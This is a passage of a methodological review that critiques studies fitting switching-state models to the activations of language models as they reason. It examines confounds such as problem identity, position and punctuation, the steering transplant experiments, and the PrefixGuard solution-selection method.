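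### An earlier model with four states

Carson and Reisizadeh's *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (2025) had already fitted switching linear rules to sentence activations. They used about 9,800 solutions from eight models and reduced the activations to 40 principal components, which kept about half the variance. They fitted one linear rule to all the data, then clustered its errors and settled on four states. On new solutions, the switching model reached an R² of 0.68, compared with 0.51 for the single rule.

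Some of that improvement comes from other changes to the model. In a separate comparison, a one-state version restricted to the same 40 components scored 0.58 and the four-state version scored 0.74. Switching between states still gives a substantial gain, but that gain doesn't show what the states represent. Carson and Reisizadeh interpreted them as phases such as "systematic decomposition" and "answer synthesis", without a test that separates those phases from other differences between sentences.

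Rules fitted to Llama-2-70B on GSM8K transferred better to another dataset than to another model. Their R² was 0.73 on the same model and dataset, 0.65 on another dataset, and 0.48 on GSM8K solutions by Mistral-7B. When a fit combines solutions from different models, it is therefore worth checking whether some states represent only which model wrote the text, much as fMRI states can represent the person scanned.

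Harrasse and colleagues fitted each model separately, which avoids this problem. They also used a contrastive encoder instead of principal components. When they tried principal components, the states were much less persistent. They think the weaker method broke solutions into too many pieces, but the contrastive encoder could also be adding persistence.

### What the controls rule out

Reasoning models solve more problems, so their states might differ only because correct solutions differ from incorrect ones. Harrasse and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on GSM8K problems that both versions of a model had solved, 1,065 for Qwen-1.5B and 1,116 for Qwen-14B. With five states, the average number of consecutive sentences in the same state rose from 2.18 to 4.73 for the smaller model and from 2.86 to 8.65 for the larger. Accuracy can't explain those differences, but solution length could.

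Another control removed a prior, which is an assumption built into the fitting procedure. The researchers describe this prior as encouraging persistence, but removing it barely changed the results. The formula in their appendix adds the same amount to every transition count, including the counts for switches, which pulls the transition probabilities towards being equal. The prior therefore can't have created the persistence, and removing it was unlikely to change the results much.

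In a more informative test, the researchers shuffled the vectors within each solution before fitting the states. For the reasoning version of Qwen-14B on GSM8K, the average stay in a state fell from 7.98 sentences to 3.04. The switching model also did worse than a single linear rule on every shuffled dataset for which they report the fit. The results therefore depend on the order of the sentences as well as on which activations occur.

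As explained earlier, though, a gradual drift can outperform shuffled data without any switching between states. A simple count of the sentences the model has written could do the same.

The researchers also shuffled the state labels, so that each fitted rule was applied to the wrong state, and the predictions became much worse. They take this as evidence that the states are real modes of the model's computation and not "spurious clustering". But any informative clustering would pass this test. Suppose one state contains geometry problems, whose vectors stay near 5, and another contains algebra problems, whose vectors stay near −5. Swapping the rules would ruin the predictions, even though neither state corresponds to a stage of reasoning. A preprocessing artefact that moved half the activations would also pass the test, for the same reason.

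Harrasse and colleagues also prove that their method can recover the true states and rules with enough data. The proof assumes that the activations come from a switching system of exactly this kind, which they acknowledge is an idealisation. *Modeling LLM Reasoning Dynamics with Structural Representations* (2026) points out that even exact inference within such a description doesn't validate it as a description of the language model.

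### Could the states represent the problem?

The encoder's training rewards it for telling problems apart. Suppose it has to pick out a sentence's neighbour from a list that also contains 10 distant sentences from the same solution and 80 sentences from other problems. Assume there are four equally common stages, and that neighbours share a stage but distant sentences in a solution don't. An encoder that represents only the problem can narrow the list to 11 sentences. One that represents only the stage can narrow it to about 21, because about 20 of the sentences from other problems share that stage. The encoder does best by representing both, but the problem is more useful than the stage.

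Something similar happens with brain recordings. In *Subject-Aware Contrastive Learning for Biosignals*, Cheng, Goh and colleagues (2020) trained contrastive encoders on electrical activity from the scalp. When an encoder was trained to distinguish each recording from those of other people, a simple classifier using its output could identify which of 16 people had produced a recording with 88.6% accuracy. When all the comparisons came from the same person, this fell to 68.4%. The first encoder therefore represented the person much more strongly, but accuracy at telling four imagined movements apart was almost the same for both (46.6% and 46.4%).

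Related evidence from language models appears in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which describes sparse autoencoders trained with a contrastive term that encourages similar features for neighbouring tokens. The resulting features reflected the subject, meaning and context of the question each token came from.

In another test, Harrasse and colleagues trained the encoder to match random, non-adjacent sentences from the same solution instead of neighbouring ones. The reasoning versions still had higher persistence in all 12 settings, so the difference between the models doesn't depend on training the encoder to match neighbours. But two random sentences from a solution most reliably share the problem they are about, so this training rewards the encoder at least as much for representing the problem.

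The states can't represent only the problem, because then they would never change within a solution. But they may do so in part. After shuffling, the average stay of 3.04 sentences for Qwen-14B was still quite long. If five states were equally common in every solution, a random order would produce stays of about 1.25 sentences. To get 3.04 by chance, one state would have to fill about 80% of a typical solution. That could be the same state everywhere, or different problems could have different dominant states. (The fitting procedure also tends to smooth over brief switches, which would lengthen the stays.)

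An analyst could find out by calculating each solution's maximum fractional occupancy (the share of the solution spent in its most common state) and checking whether that state differs between problems. The appendices contain neither this check nor any other control for problem identity. The analyst could also retrain the encoder using only comparisons within the same problem, following Cheng and colleagues.

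### Could they represent position or wording?

Harrasse and colleagues tested whether the states were specific to one dataset by training an encoder on GSM8K, freezing it, and using it on the other three. They then fitted four states to each dataset. GSM8K, SVAMP and MMLU-Pro had similar transition probabilities, with similarity scores of at least 0.85 out of 1, while MATH-500 matched less well.

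Two systems can score above 0.85 even if they change states in different ways. Suppose two four-state systems each remain in their current state 80% of the time, but one visits its states in a fixed order and the other chooses its next state at random. The paper's formula gives them a similarity of 0.88. The researchers also compared the centres of the states, but they first rotated one set to fit the other, so a state for calculation in one dataset could match a state for checking in another. Their best evidence is that rules fitted to one of the three similar datasets still outperform a single linear rule on the others.

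Even perfect transfer wouldn't rule out that the hidden states track position in the solution, because every solution has a beginning and an end. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained probes to read the step number from Llama-3.1-8B's activations just before each new step. Probes trained on GSM8K identified steps 1 to 5 with accuracies of 0.85 to 1.00 on MATH-500 and a broader set of questions. The probes also transferred between the base model and the version trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, which is one of the pairs in Harrasse's study.

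Sun and colleagues interpret this as a representation of progress in reasoning rather than formatting, partly because the probes worked on solutions without numbered steps. The representation could equally be a count of how much the model has written. Either way, the activations contain position information that transfers between datasets, and a state model could easily use it.

The hidden states' agreement with named stages of reasoning has the same weakness. Harrasse and colleagues had another language model label each GSM8K sentence with a stage, such as setting up the problem, calculating or checking. For Qwen-1.5B, one state contained 78% of the sentences that expressed uncertainty and 68% of those that checked earlier work. In each of the three models they examined, sentences giving the final answer were concentrated in one state.

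Final answers come at the end, so a state that represented only position would also include them. The sentences that set up the problem are some evidence against this explanation, because they come at the beginning but were spread over several states.

The states could also reflect punctuation. The researchers recorded each activation at the end of a sentence, where the token is usually a punctuation mark. Doubt in a chain of thought is often phrased as a question, so a state for uncertainty could be partly a state for question marks. An analyst could test this by comparing questions that express doubt with questions that don't, such as restatements of the original problem.

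The choice of layer raises a similar concern about the next word. Harrasse and colleagues say they prefer middle layers because the last layer mostly reflects the token the model is about to produce. But for the three smaller pairs, the averages in the table above come from the last layer. At the end of a sentence, activations in that layer could differ depending on whether the model is about to write "Wait" or "So". Averages that include a middle layer are similar, so the next word can't fully explain the results, but it could affect what individual states mean.

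The appendices contain no controls for sentence length or position in the solution. Position would be easy to check, as *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) did when it clustered reasoning steps with k-means and calculated the average position of the steps in each cluster. A stricter check would be to calculate the conditional mutual information between state and stage, given the sentence's position, length and final punctuation mark.

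### Transplanting the states into another model

Harrasse and colleagues also tested the states by intervention, which is rarely possible in fMRI. They used the states from reasoning models to steer the corresponding base models. Every 20 tokens, they found the reasoning model's state nearest to the base model's activation. They then looked up the state most likely to come next and nudged the activation in the direction given by the reasoning model's rules for that state.

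They tested this on problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts. With steering, Qwen-1.5B solved 60% of its 50 such GSM8K problems at least once in eight new attempts, and Llama-8B solved 46% of its 30. On the other datasets, the models solved between 22% and 33%. The researchers conclude that the transplanted dynamics improved the base models' reasoning.

The comparison with zero exaggerates the effect. The researchers chose these problems because the base model had failed them, but whether an attempt succeeds depends partly on chance. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time will fail eight attempts in a row 43% of the time, and then has a 57% chance of solving it at least once in the next eight. The researchers needed to give the unsteered model eight new attempts at the same problems, but they don't report doing so.

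They don't report steering with a random nudge of the same size either. This control is especially important because they steered the last layer. No later layer processed the nudge, so it could influence the solution only by changing which token came next. A random nudge would also change some tokens, which could make the eight attempts varied enough for one of them to succeed.

It is also unclear how much of a reasoning policy the method transfers. In the reasoning models, the average chance of staying in the same state was about 0.8. Whenever that chance is above one half, the most likely next state is the current one. The nudge would therefore usually encourage the base model to stay in its current state, and would seldom move it from, say, calculating to checking.

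In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) ran the missing kind of control. They used a small sparse autoencoder to sort sentence activations into 5 to 15 categories of reasoning, then trained a steering direction for each category. The reasoning model determined when to steer the base model and which category's direction to use. In two pairs where the reasoning model was trained by reinforcement learning, steering closed about 77% of the accuracy gap between the base and reasoning models.

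| What they changed | Share of the gap closed, 1.5B model | Share of the gap closed, 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| Random category | 20–28% for the two models | 20–28% for the two models |
| Random directions of the same length | −28% | −13% |
| Random positions in the text | −8% | 28% |

Random directions made the base models worse, so the learned directions clearly mattered. The choice of category mattered too, but steering with the wrong one still closed some of the gap. Accuracy can therefore improve even when the state's name is wrong for the situation.

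Venhoff and colleagues, however, closed almost none of the gap on the two pairs that Harrasse's team used for transplanting, with results from −8.5% to 5.7% across three maths benchmarks. The studies don't contradict each other, because Venhoff's team used a different method and measured accuracy on whole benchmarks instead of repeated attempts at hard problems. But the difference in results is a good reason to run the random control before accepting the larger effect.

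The same direction can also have different effects in two models. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) found a direction in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B that made the reasoning version backtrack (abandon a line of thought and try another) but did not make the base model do so. Someone who tested only the reasoning model might have named the direction "backtracking", which would be wrong for the base model.

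### Using the states to choose solutions

The more practical experiment used the states to abandon unpromising solutions early. Harrasse and colleagues first estimated which states tended to occur in incorrect solutions. For each new problem, the model wrote the first quarter of four solutions. A fixed formula scored these openings, partly by how much time they spent in the states linked to incorrect solutions, and the model completed only the one with the best score. The model also made some new attempts, and a second formula chose the final answer.

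This method, PrefixGuard, beat self-consistency, which takes the most common answer from several attempts, in 11 of 12 settings, with an average improvement of 4.5 percentage points. Many of the gains were small compared with the variation between runs. The largest, 12.5 points, came from a setting where self-consistency scored 87.5% with a standard deviation of 21.7. But the overall improvement is probably real, because if the two methods were equally good and the settings were independent, PrefixGuard would win at least 11 of 12 only 0.3% of the time.

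It also counts against the idea that the states represent only the problem. All four openings are attempts at the same problem, so information about the problem wouldn't help to choose between them. The score must depend partly on something about the individual solution.

That something need not be a stage of reasoning, or even a state. The formula also includes a separate measure of quality from the encoder, and the researchers don't report how well the formula works without the states. They also don't compare it with choosing openings by length or wording. Sun and colleagues made a similar comparison when they predicted whether a solution would be correct. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1, the number of steps alone scored 0.65 and features from the activations scored 0.85. The activations still scored 0.85 when they balanced correct and incorrect solutions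 for length. The signal in these activations therefore reflects more than length, and PrefixGuard's signal may too.

Even then, a state can be useful and have the wrong name. Suppose a state tracks question marks, and the model writes more questions when it is about to fail. Abandoning solutions that spend a lot of time in this state would improve accuracy. An analyst who had named the state "self-monitoring" might take the improvement as evidence for that name, but it would be just as large if the state were called "question marks".

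A better test of a state's name is whether changing the state changes the behaviour the name describes. Sun and colleagues identified a region of activations that the model reaches just before its final answer. The model's reasoning became shorter after moderate pushes towards this region and longer after pushes away from it, with little change in accuracy. To test the name "self-monitoring", an analyst could push the model towards that state and count the sentences that check earlier work. The count should rise more than it does after equally large pushes towards other states or in random directions, and it should include checks that aren't phrased as questions.
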